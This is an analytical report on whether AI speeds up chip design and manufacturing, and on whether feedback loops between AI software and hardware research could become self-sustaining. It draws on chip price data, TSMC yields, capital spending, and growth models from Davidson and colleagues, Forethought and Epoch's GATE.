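The most obvious change in compute growth came in 2023, when quarterly sales rose about sixfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* notes that this followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Synopsys and Cadence had been selling AI design tools since 2020 and 2021, so a surge in demand explains the timing better than the tools do. Growth has been slower since then.

Sales depend on how much companies spend, so the price of computing power is a better test of technical progress. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. This looks like a jump between product generations rather than a lasting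 change in the trend.

A longer comparison also shows no clear acceleration. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. The gain was roughly 46% a year up to early 2023, when the H100 was the main product, and 48% to 60% a year after that. The later rate depends on whether the period ends when the GB300 first shipped or at the end of 2025, so the difference between the earlier and later rates is too small to conclude much.

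Prices may hide some technical progress because they include the chip designer's profit. If production costs fell from 40% to 25% of the price, performance per dollar of production cost would have risen 60% even if performance per dollar of price had stayed flat. Nvidia's margins grew during the AI boom, so manufacturing may have improved faster than prices suggest.

TSMC's defect densities are closer to what fab tools are meant to improve. In April 2025, TSMC said that N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than N3, N5 or N7 had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. But N5, which entered mass production in 2020, had the fastest early decline in defects, and N2's decline closely matched N3's. A year later, TSMC said that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as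 AI demand surges* (2026).

If AI tools had been the main influence on yield, each node should have improved faster than the one before. N5's fast decline in defects doesn't fit that pattern. But N2 uses a new type of transistor, so keeping pace with N3 may itself be an achievement. TSMC's explanation is that large production volumes and many different products help its engineers find defects sooner. That could explain the improvement without AI, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

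There is even less evidence on cycle times. Nenni reports that TSMC's AI systems shorten them, but gives no figure. TSMC has also cut the time from development to volume production by 30% for CoWoS and by 75% for SoIC, its technology for stacking dies, but Nenni doesn't link these reductions to AI.

To connect any of these trends to AI, outsiders would need the yields of particular accelerators, cycle times by node, the output of individual machines and the dates fabs installed each tool. TSMC and its competitors publish almost none of this. The newest tools are also too recent for their effects to be measured. A chip that engineers start designing with 2026 agents will probably not help train a model until 2028 or later, so the sales record mostly reflects tools from the early 2020s.

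### Do better language models make better fab tools?

The loop requires better AI models to lead to better chipmaking, and this link has the least evidence. Most AI in fabs consists of small models trained on one company's sensor readings or defect images, often with methods older than large language models. If OpenAI released a more capable model, it would not improve a program that predicts etch depth using data from 900 wafers.

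Language models spread into chip factories in 2026. Daws (2026), in *Samsung taps Mistral AI models for semiconductor manufacturing*, reports that Samsung has partnered with the French AI company Mistral to run models on its own premises for manufacturing and engineering. TSMC uses generative AI to fine-tune process settings, according to Nenni, though this could mean a specialised model rather than a language model. These projects show that large chipmakers expect newer AI to be useful, but not that it has helped them make more chips.

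Samsung's choice also suggests that fabs may use AI that lags behind the most capable models. Chipmakers guard their process data closely, so they have good reason to prefer models they can run themselves. The most capable models usually run in data centres that their developers or cloud companies control. Fabs would still benefit from progress in AI, but perhaps a year late and with a weaker model.

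Language models could plausibly speed up the approval of process changes. McKinsey writes that reviewing and qualifying a change to a manufacturing process typically takes 9 to 12 months. Generative AI can search earlier changes and suggest how many wafers to test and which measurements matter most. McKinsey estimates that this could cut approval times by up to 20%, or about two months. The saving would come from helping engineers plan their tests better, so it depends on how many of their current tests are unnecessary.

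Language models could also help by writing the software for the small models. An engineer who needs a separate predictor for each of 200 machines might build them in weeks rather than years. That would spread existing methods through a fab sooner, though each predictor would still need data from measured wafers.

The link to frontier models is much stronger in chip design. Circuit code is text, and many of the skills that make a model good at software also help it write and check circuits. OpenAI used its own models on Jalapeño, and Synopsys now sells design agents. If the loop through AI tools becomes visible soon, it will probably be in design. But Jalapeño's production run in 2026 is small, so its effect on total compute is still minor.

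### The route through money

Better AI also leads to more chips when it prompts companies to spend more on computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's price data imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that making the four largest designers' chips cost roughly $53 billion. About a quarter of the spending on chips therefore went to manufacturing, including dies, memory, packaging and other parts.

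TSMC spent $13.8 billion on new capacity and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界, and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion over the year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept this budget even as it raised its sales forecast. 张 cites analysts who expect TSMC to spend more in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion and a high of $90 billion from UBS. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way.

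The effects of this spending are easy to see. Nenni reports that TSMC planned nine new or converted fab phases a year for 2025 and 2026, twice its historical average, and that first-year output at 2 nanometres should be 45% higher than at 3 nanometres. Bajarin's *Masters of the Supply Chain* (2026) gives TSMC's CoWoS target for the end of 2026 as 140,000 wafers a month, about double the level a year earlier. No AI tool has been shown to raise a fab's output by a comparable amount.

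Memory makers are expanding too. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in September 2026, and more in the second half. Customers have committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, to secure future supply. *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房，位元供给增速仍只有20%出头* (李, 2026) reports that nearly half of Micron's spending that fiscal year will go to buildings, up from about a third the year before. Analysts expect the year's spending to total around $55 billion.

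Even so, the additional memory will take years to arrive. Micron expects two of its new fabs to start production in mid-2027 and two more in mid-2028. It forecasts that the industry's supply of memory, measured in bits, will grow by only a little over 20% in each of those years. HBM's growing need for wafer area is part of the reason. Bajarin likewise argues that money alone can't resolve the shortages quickly.

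It is also unclear how much of the money comes from AI revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that cash flow comes from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and software, and the companies have to borrow or draw on savings for any spending beyond it. Better AI encourages this spending mainly by raising expectations of future profits. If those profits don't come, the funding could stop even while the models continue to improve.

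AI tools can reduce the cost of building fabs by helping to plan construction. McKinsey describes a large project in North America where software compared many possible building schedules, accounting for workers, cranes and deliveries of materials. The software identified more than 90 possible improvements, and the team cut the schedule by two months (10%) and costs by 12%. This is a single project, with no comparable fab built without the software to measure these savings against.

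Opening plants two months sooner could still increase chip supply more than most improvements inside a fab. If every new logic, memory and packaging plant did so, the supply of new chips would eventually run two months ahead of schedule. At the current growth rate, that equals a 17% increase in chips. It would also ease a shortage that has limited production, since TSMC has lacked cleanroom space for more N3 machines. But a building finished early adds no chips until its machines arrive, and TSMC describes the supply of equipment as tight.

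### What would count as proof?

A chipmaker could measure the effect of an AI tool by introducing it on some production lines before others. Comparing the same line before and after isn't enough, because yields usually rise anyway as engineers gain experience. The comparison should subtract the improvement on similar lines that don't have the tool yet:

effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

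Suppose yield rises from 70% to 78% on a line with the tool and from 71% to 76% on one without it. The tool's effect is then 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points, or about 4% more good dies. With only two lines, the difference could be due to chance, so the company would need to repeat the comparison on many lines, ideally choosing at random which ones get the tool first.

TSMC is well placed to make this comparison because it runs the same processes in several fabs, and Nenni reports that its overseas fabs reach yields comparable to those in Taiwan. But engineers share what they learn, so if the tool finds a faulty setting in Tainan and engineers also correct it in Arizona, the comparison will underestimate the tool's effect.

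This would show that an AI tool helps, but not that progress in AI makes the tool better. To test that, the company could have two groups of engineers investigate the same past failures, one using a language model from 2024 and the other using one from 2026, and record how often and how quickly each group finds the true cause. It could then run both models on comparable production lines and count the good accelerator dies. If both lines improved equally, the fab would have gained from using AI, but not from two years of progress in the models.

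## What would make the loop self-sustaining?

Even if AI improves chip manufacturing and better chips speed up AI development, each round of gains can be smaller than the last. Whether the gains shrink depends on how quickly research gets harder as a technology improves and on how much of that research AI can do in place of people.

### One technology that improves itself

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Twice as many researchers then work on the next doubling, but it requires more research because the researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

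Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, measure this with a number r, the returns to research. It counts how many times a technology's performance doubles when the total research that has gone into it doubles. If r is 0.5, each doubling of performance takes four times as much work as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, and twice the workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. In general:

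next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| Returns to research (r) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 6.9 months | 4 months | 2.3 months |

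Below 1, progress continues but gradually slows. At exactly 1 its pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit within 41 and 28 months, respectively. Mathematicians call the point where the formula reaches infinity a singularity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. If a model predicts a singularity, something the model leaves out must take over before that point. World population is a real example. According to Davidson and his co-authors, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. Growth has slowed since then.

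For software, estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. The same note lists 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image recognition models and 3.5 for problem solvers. After allowing for the compute that experiments need, it gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for AI software today.

### When software and hardware help each other

The amount of research AI can do depends on hardware as well as software:

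AI labour = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on chips

An improvement in either technology therefore gives both research fields more AI labour, so two feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain each other.

Suppose AI does half of the tasks in software research and 5% of those in hardware research, while a fixed number of people do the rest. Suppose also that r is 1 for software and 5 for hardware. If a company doubles its spending on chips, its AI labour doubles. Because AI does half of the tasks in software research, total effort there rises by half a doubling (a factor of 1.41), and software improves by the same amount. Effort in hardware research rises by only 0.05 doublings, but hardware improves by 0.25 doublings because r is 5. Together, the two improvements increase AI labour by another 0.75 doublings.

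In the next round, these 0.75 doublings lead to 0.56 more, then 0.42, and so on. The series adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 doublings, so AI labour ends up 16 times as large as it otherwise would. With software research alone, each round would be half the size of the last, and the total would be two doublings, or a factor of four.

If AI does 10% of hardware research instead of 5%, the hardware part rises to 0.5 and the sum reaches 1. Each round is then as large as the one before, so the loop sustains itself. Above 10%, each round is larger than the last.

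### The condition for the whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to an economy where AI also does other research and ordinary work. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if:

r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + (r_A ÷ w) × f_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of tasks that AI does in place of people:

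- f_S is the share in AI software research.
- f_H is the share in hardware research.
- f_A is the share in research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy.
- f_Y is the share in producing ordinary goods and services.

The three r values are the returns to research in the first three of these fields, and w is the share of national income that goes to workers, about 60%. General research and ordinary production matter because a richer economy can buy more chips. The model divides r_A by w because higher productivity also lets companies invest in more machines and buildings, which raise output again. Production has a weight of 1 because it doesn't depend on new ideas that get harder to find.

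In the calibration, r is 1 for software, 5 for hardware and about 0.32 for general research, which gives:

f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y > 1

Automating 20% of hardware research would therefore be enough by itself to make the loop self-sustaining. Doubling AI labour would then raise hardware research effort by 0.2 doublings, or 15%, which would double computing power per dollar. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to 7.53, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.53, or 13%.

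The effect of automation rises steeply below the threshold too. The loop multiplies an outside push by 1.4 if the sum is 0.3, by 2.5 if it is 0.6, and by 10 if it is 0.9. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating 8% of tasks would already double the long-run growth of output. They also write that automating a hardware research task matters about ten times as much as automating a production task. But the weights in the formula give a ratio of five for those two kinds of task, and a ratio close to ten for hardware research compared with general research.

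Once the sum exceeds 1, the time until the singularity depends on more than the sum:

| Share of tasks AI does | Sum | Time to the singularity in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Under 6 years |

The last case is the fastest even though its sum isn't the highest, probably because AI software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy. Davidson and his co-authors warn in the column that an economy just above the threshold may need many decades to reach the singularity, and they say their result is about what is possible.

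### How fast can a loop through chips turn?

The growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but an idea for a better chip produces no AI labour until a fab has made the chip and someone has installed it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of a feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth can't reach a singularity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Faster-than-exponential growth is possible with a fixed generation time. If a chip loop took three years per round, and successive rounds improved performance by factors of 2, 4 and 16, performance would rise 128-fold in nine years but would still be finite at any given date. Ord also describes equations whose solutions grow faster than any exponential and never reach a singularity. In one, the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), where A is the AI's capability. The usual models exclude such cases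 because they set the rate proportional to a simple power of A.

For chips, the delays would matter early. Even if AI cut design and testing time to zero, wafer processing, packaging and installation would still take about 8 to 11 months. In the table of doubling times, the second doubling takes only 6.9 months when r = 5. AI could shorten some of these delays, but a fab would have to work in an entirely different way to finish a wafer in days. The software loop doesn't have to wait for wafers, so in a very fast acceleration it would probably advance faster, while hardware would provide larger but less frequent jumps.

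### Where the 5 comes from

The high weight on hardware research comes from the history of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares this growth with the research behind it. The paper divides the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, which it calls research effort.

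Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end as at the beginning. This decline is weaker evidence against self-sustaining progress in chips than it sounds, because the returns to research depend on how much improvement came with the additional effort. Density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years and research effort doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density.

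Bloom and colleagues express the same relationship as an equation:

growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A and S both grow at steady rates, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips, β is 7% ÷ 35% = 0.2, so the weight in the condition is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. For the whole US economy, β is more than 3, so doubling research effort brings less than a third of a doubling in productivity.

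Research productivity fell quickly in chips, even though chips have the lowest β of all the cases in the study, because companies increased their research so much that they used up ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies did this because better chips were useful almost everywhere.

The estimate also depends on whose research counts:

| R&D counted | Growth of research effort per year | Returns to research | Automation share at which hardware alone suffices |
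|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.8% | 5.1 | 19% |
| Narrow: each company's R&D weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 4.8% | 7.3 | 14% |
| Broad: all R&D of chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 7.6% | 4.6 | 22% |
| Intel only | 13.6% | 2.6 | 39% |

The Intel figure is probably too pessimistic. In 1971, Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's R&D, so much of its later growth reflects a small company becoming a large one.

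### What chip research needs besides thinking

Research effort in this study means everything that R&D budgets pay for, including test wafers, pilot lines and lithography machines. AI researchers in a data centre can replace the people but not the equipment. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought allow for this in their 2025 note. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, the returns to more thinking alone fall from 5 to 3.

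With a weight of 3, AI would have to do 33% of the thinking in hardware research for hardware alone to sustain the loop. In the example where AI does half of software research, the required share of hardware research rises from 10% to 17%. The 60% is an assumption, and the true share is probably lower for manufacturing processes than for circuit design, because manufacturing processes need tests on real wafers.

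Some of the historical gains may also have come from outside the R&D budgets. Bloom and colleagues mention that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, can improve chips. Fabs also learned from making more chips, as TSMC still does. If these sources grew along with research, the ratio of 5 includes their contribution as well as that of research. A sudden surge of AI researchers wouldn't increase these other sources.

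Expanding research quickly could also make it less efficient. The industry's research effort took about ten years to double. Bloom and colleagues accept that doubling research within a year could lead to more duplicated work, while a gradual increase gives companies time to avoid it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise notes that additional researchers may repeat each other's work, and that important projects can be hard to divide among many people.

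The returns may also be falling as transistors approach physical limits. Bloom and colleagues assumed density kept growing at 35% a year. If it now doubles every three years while research effort still grows by 6.8% a year, each doubling of research brings only 3.4 doublings of density. If thinking is also 60% of the inputs, the weight falls to 2. AI would then have to do about half the thinking in hardware research for hardware alone to sustain the loop.

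However, density is only one way to improve a chip. The 2025 note arrives at a similar value of 5 for computing power per dollar, which also reflects better architectures, lower energy use and cheaper production. It also adjusts its estimate upwards, because better chips let companies train more capable models as well as run more copies of existing ones. This could double r from 3 to 6, but r might fall back to 4 as ideas get harder to find, and physical limits would lower it further. Davidson and his co-authors still expect r to be comfortably above 1, and think this loop would more likely than not accelerate by itself once AI does all the thinking.

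These corrections therefore weaken the estimate of 5 more than the conclusion that hardware research has unusually high returns. An r of 2 would still be far above the 0.32 for general research, but it would raise the threshold from 20% to 50%. AI would then need to be able to do half of chip engineers' jobs, not just some of their routine work.

### When tasks can't replace each other

The condition treats tasks as fairly good substitutes. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. If AI does 20% of the tasks, research effort is proportional to:

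(AI labour)^0.2 × (human labour)^0.8

If AI labour grows 1,000-fold and the number of people stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4. Another 1,000-fold increase in AI labour would quadruple it again. More work on the tasks AI does can always make up for a shortage of work on the tasks people do.

Some tasks in chip development can't substitute for others. For example, no number of simulated recipes can replace a reliability test on a real chip. Suppose a project consists of steps that engineers have to complete one after another, and AI takes over the steps that used to take 20% of the time. Even if AI finishes them instantly, the other 80% remains, so the project runs only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

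This also weakens the loop as AI grows. The strength of the hardware part depends on how much a small increase in AI labour speeds up research, which depends on the share of the project's time that AI's steps still take. In the sequential example, that share starts at 20%. When AI works twice as fast, its steps take 10 of the project's 90 time units, or 11%. With a weight of 5, the strength of the loop drops from 1 to 0.56 after one doubling of AI speed. In the column, Davidson and his co-authors call this "endogenous dampening", a term they take from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

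They reply that AI can also take over new tasks while this happens. Their paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the sequential example, we can calculate what fast enough means:

| Speed of AI at its steps, compared with people | AI's share of the project time if it always does the same 20% of steps | Share of steps AI would have to do to keep its share of the time at 20% |
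|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 20% |
| 2× | 11% | 33% |
| 10× | 2.4% | 71% |
| 100× | 0.2% | 96% |

The middle column shows the loop dying out, and the last column shows the share of steps AI would have to do to keep it going. That share is 71% by the time AI is ten times as fast as people, and nearly 100% by the time it is 100 times as fast. Most research is less constrained than this example, because engineers can do many tasks in parallel and change their methods when some kinds of work become quick. Real chip research probably lies between the two formulas.

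The reply is therefore mathematically correct, but it changes what AI would have to do. With good substitutes, the loop could sustain itself while AI did a modest, fixed share of hardware research, but with poor ones, AI has to keep taking over the tasks that are hardest for it, including physical work in a laboratory or fab.

Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar pattern within AI software, which they call growth spurts. AI may greatly speed up the improvement of some algorithms but not of others that a model also needs. If a model's kernels already run at 50% of the maximum possible speed, even a perfect AI programmer can at most double their speed. Progress may then accelerate only until the slower-improving algorithms limit it.

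### Why better-run fabs don't count fivefold

The weight of 5 applies only to AI that does hardware research, because it comes from four decades of research that kept making transistors smaller. A model that detects faults in an etching machine, or a scheduler that picks the next wafer, helps a fab get more out of the technology it already has. It does no hardware research, so it doesn't raise f_H.

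The condition includes the work of running a fab in f_Y, the production of ordinary goods and services, which has a weight of 1. Chip factories are such a small part of the economy that f_Y would hardly change if AI did all the work in them. This probably understates the factories' importance, because AI depends more on chips than on the output of the average industry. A model with a separate sector for chip production would give them more weight. In Forethought's separate loop through chip production, the growth comes from robots that build fabs and more robots, not from higher yield.

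Yield can't rise above 100%, but a gain in yield or uptime still increases AI labour, by an amount that depends on the rest of the loop. Suppose a cleaner fab permanently increases the supply of accelerators by 10%. AI labour is eventually 21% higher (1.1²) if the strength of the loop is 0.5, and 46% higher (1.1⁴) if it is 0.75. The same gain therefore has a larger effect when the loop is closer to the threshold, but it doesn't make the loop stronger.

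Other tools in this report do count as hardware research. AI agents that write and check circuit code, the optimisation of arithmetic circuits in OpenAI's Jalapeño, and algorithms that search for etching recipes all take over tasks in developing new chips or processes. A recipe algorithm counts as production, however, if a fab only uses it to copy a finished process to another machine. Virtual wafers count as research when engineers use them to develop a new node.

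Nobody appears to have published an estimate of f_H. It measures how much of the work AI has taken over, which differs from the share of engineers who use AI or the share of tasks where AI helps. If an engineer writes code four times faster with AI but still has to guide and review it, AI has taken over only part of the task. In his history of hardware development, Wang writes that tests of AI agents from 2023 to 2026 show progress in generating, repairing and verifying designs. These tests don't establish that the agents can deliver working chips.

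Automating chip design alone could contribute a noticeable part of the sum, well before AI can run an experiment in a fab. As a rough example, writing the specification and the circuit code takes 15% of the project's time in Wang's central case for a custom chip. If AI took over all of this work, and chip design made up half of all hardware research, f_H would be 7.5%. This would add 0.38 to the sum with a weight of 5, or 0.23 with a weight of 3. The one-half share is invented for this example, and current agents don't do all of this work by themselves.

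### How strong is the software loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to measure how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They left out chips and looked only at the loop in which better AI models help to find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. For capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Past models suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, so the last factor is 6.5.

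The middle factor is how much one more point on the index increases research effort. The product exceeds 1 if this factor is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. They assumed that AI did not make engineers more productive at the start of this period. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

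By this estimate, the software loop has 9 ÷ 15, or about 0.6, of the strength it needs. The true figure for those months may well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to engineers' tasks, while research also needs compute. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4.4% per point, which would give the loop about 0.3 of the strength it needs.

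The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all improvements together. If algorithms improve sixfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research rises from 1 to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly equal to the estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows ninefold a year and algorithms improve only threefold, the threshold doubles from about 15% to about 30%.

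The estimate is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so a point on the index may have added little in early 2025 and a lot more in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing and don't rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining soon. But their calculation makes it unlikely that the loop was already self-sustaining during the period they studied, unless algorithms improved much faster than they assumed.

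They list hardware research as an extension for later work. The two models define their terms differently, so adding their results gives only a rough idea of how much hardware would have to contribute. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, hardware research would have to supply the other 0.4. AI could do this by taking over 8% of hardware research if the weight is 5, or 13% if it is 3. If the software loop has a strength of only 0.3, the shares rise to 14% and 23%.

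## What role does the chip loop play in AI forecasts?

Many forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development, but they disagree about how much chips will contribute. Some include AI-driven chip improvements in their models, while others take future computing power as given or leave chips out because they expect software to improve much faster.

### Forethought's three loops

In its 2025 essay, Forethought separates three loops. The software loop covers everything that improves AI without more computing power, such as better training algorithms and data. The chip technology loop covers the thinking behind research at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips without more factories. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

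Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the training data themselves. It also produces gains soonest, since training a new model takes about three months. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices at companies that don't develop AI. Its experiments are also physical, so an AI system can't quickly check its own ideas. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

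| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it keeps accelerating by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model (months) | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Changing the fabs and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building fabs (years) | 80% | 10^5-fold on Earth, 10^14-fold with all the sun's energy |

The odds apply only if AI already does all the work in a loop, and they exclude obstacles such as regulation and war. The 65% therefore doesn't measure the chance that today's AI tools for chip designers will start a runaway loop.

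The last column measures effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For software, Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, while a human brain learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore bring a 10^5-fold gain, and Forethought guesses that another 10^7-fold might be possible beyond that. For chips, it expects only a 100-fold gain from the current technology. The rest of the chip gain would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computation. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold gain equals two years of progress at that pace.

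Forethought describes three plausible ways the loops could combine. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only once robots build fabs. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about 1,000-fold and then stalls until the slower chip loops catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking before software reaches its limits.

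### Where the odds come from

The odds come from a companion note in which Davidson and colleagues estimate the returns to research (r) for each loop. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For software, they use an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If this is a 90% range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 61%, close to the 50% they give.

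The 65% for chip technology is harder to reconstruct because they don't say how much they lower r for physical limits after adjusting it from 5 to 3, then 6, then 4, as described in the previous section.

The weakest step is the doubling of r from 3 to 6 for smarter models, because Davidson and colleagues give no data for the size of this effect. Without that step, the later cut by a third would take r from 3 to 2 rather than from 6 to 4, before any allowance for physical limits.

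The starting value of r matters just as much. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses the same study of chip research by Bloom and colleagues, but measures progress by the industry's productivity instead of transistor density. This gives an r of 2.5 rather than 5. If thinking is 60% of the research inputs, r falls to 1.5, and if it is cut by another third, it falls to exactly 1. These two reasonable changes remove the whole margin above 1. The 65% odds seem to reflect such doubts, since a confident estimate near 4 would justify much higher odds.

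The 80% for chip production comes from an argument rather than a measurement. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which puts r at 1, the threshold. If the robots also improve their own technology, r rises above 1. Scarcer raw materials could reduce r to below 1, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

Because the loops reinforce each other, Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain itself would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%. Their 75% estimate is lower because the same problem could weaken both loops. For example, if research depends mostly on slow experiments, smarter AI won't speed up software or chip research very much.

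### Forecasts in which chips respond to AI

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a forecast with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, that included AI's effect on chip research. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the tasks in the economy to being able to do all of them. It divides the growth in effective compute needed for that transition by the rate at which effective compute grows. That rate comes from a simulation of software research, hardware research and rising spending on training, in which AI gradually takes over research tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected the transition to take about three years.

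A rough calculation shows that AI's effect on chip improvement matters little over such a short period. If effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, the transition takes 3.4 years at the rates given earlier, with algorithms improving sixfold a year and computing power growing 2.5-fold. Part of the growth in computing power comes from chips that deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If AI immediately doubled the pace of that improvement, the transition would take 3.0 years. If the better chips began to arrive only after two years, it would take 3.2 years, about two months less than without them.

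*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, links AI to chips through spending. The growth rate of computing power per dollar depends on how much the economy spends on chip research. As AI makes the economy richer, spending on both research and chips rises. The model doesn't count AI researchers separately, so a sudden abundance of cheap AI labour speeds up chip research only to the extent that spending rises.

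*GATE* also distinguishes between software, which improves every chip already running, and hardware research, which improves only new chips. It assumes that progress slows as technology nears its limits. If a million-fold improvement were possible in total, the same research effort would produce half the original growth rate after the first thousandfold improvement.

*GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for fabs, but represents them as extra costs rather than waiting time. The cost of new compute is:

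cost = V × ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a)

V is the cost of replacing all existing compute at current prices, x is the yearly addition as a share of the existing stock, and a and χ determine how quickly costs rise. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding 50% in a year costs 0.8 times V, adding 100% costs 2.3 times V, and adding 200% costs 8.7 times V. Despite these rising costs, anyone who pays enough gets the compute without waiting for a fab, so *GATE* may overstate how quickly chip supply can respond to a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

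According to 80,000 Hours, the model's default settings start from AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks. The modeled economy doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. These results include AI's effects on the whole economy, so they can't show how much of the growth comes from better chips.

### Forecasts that take compute as given

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's model of the period after AI masters coding assumed no growth in compute, so faster chip progress couldn't affect how quickly AI then became superintelligent (far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks).

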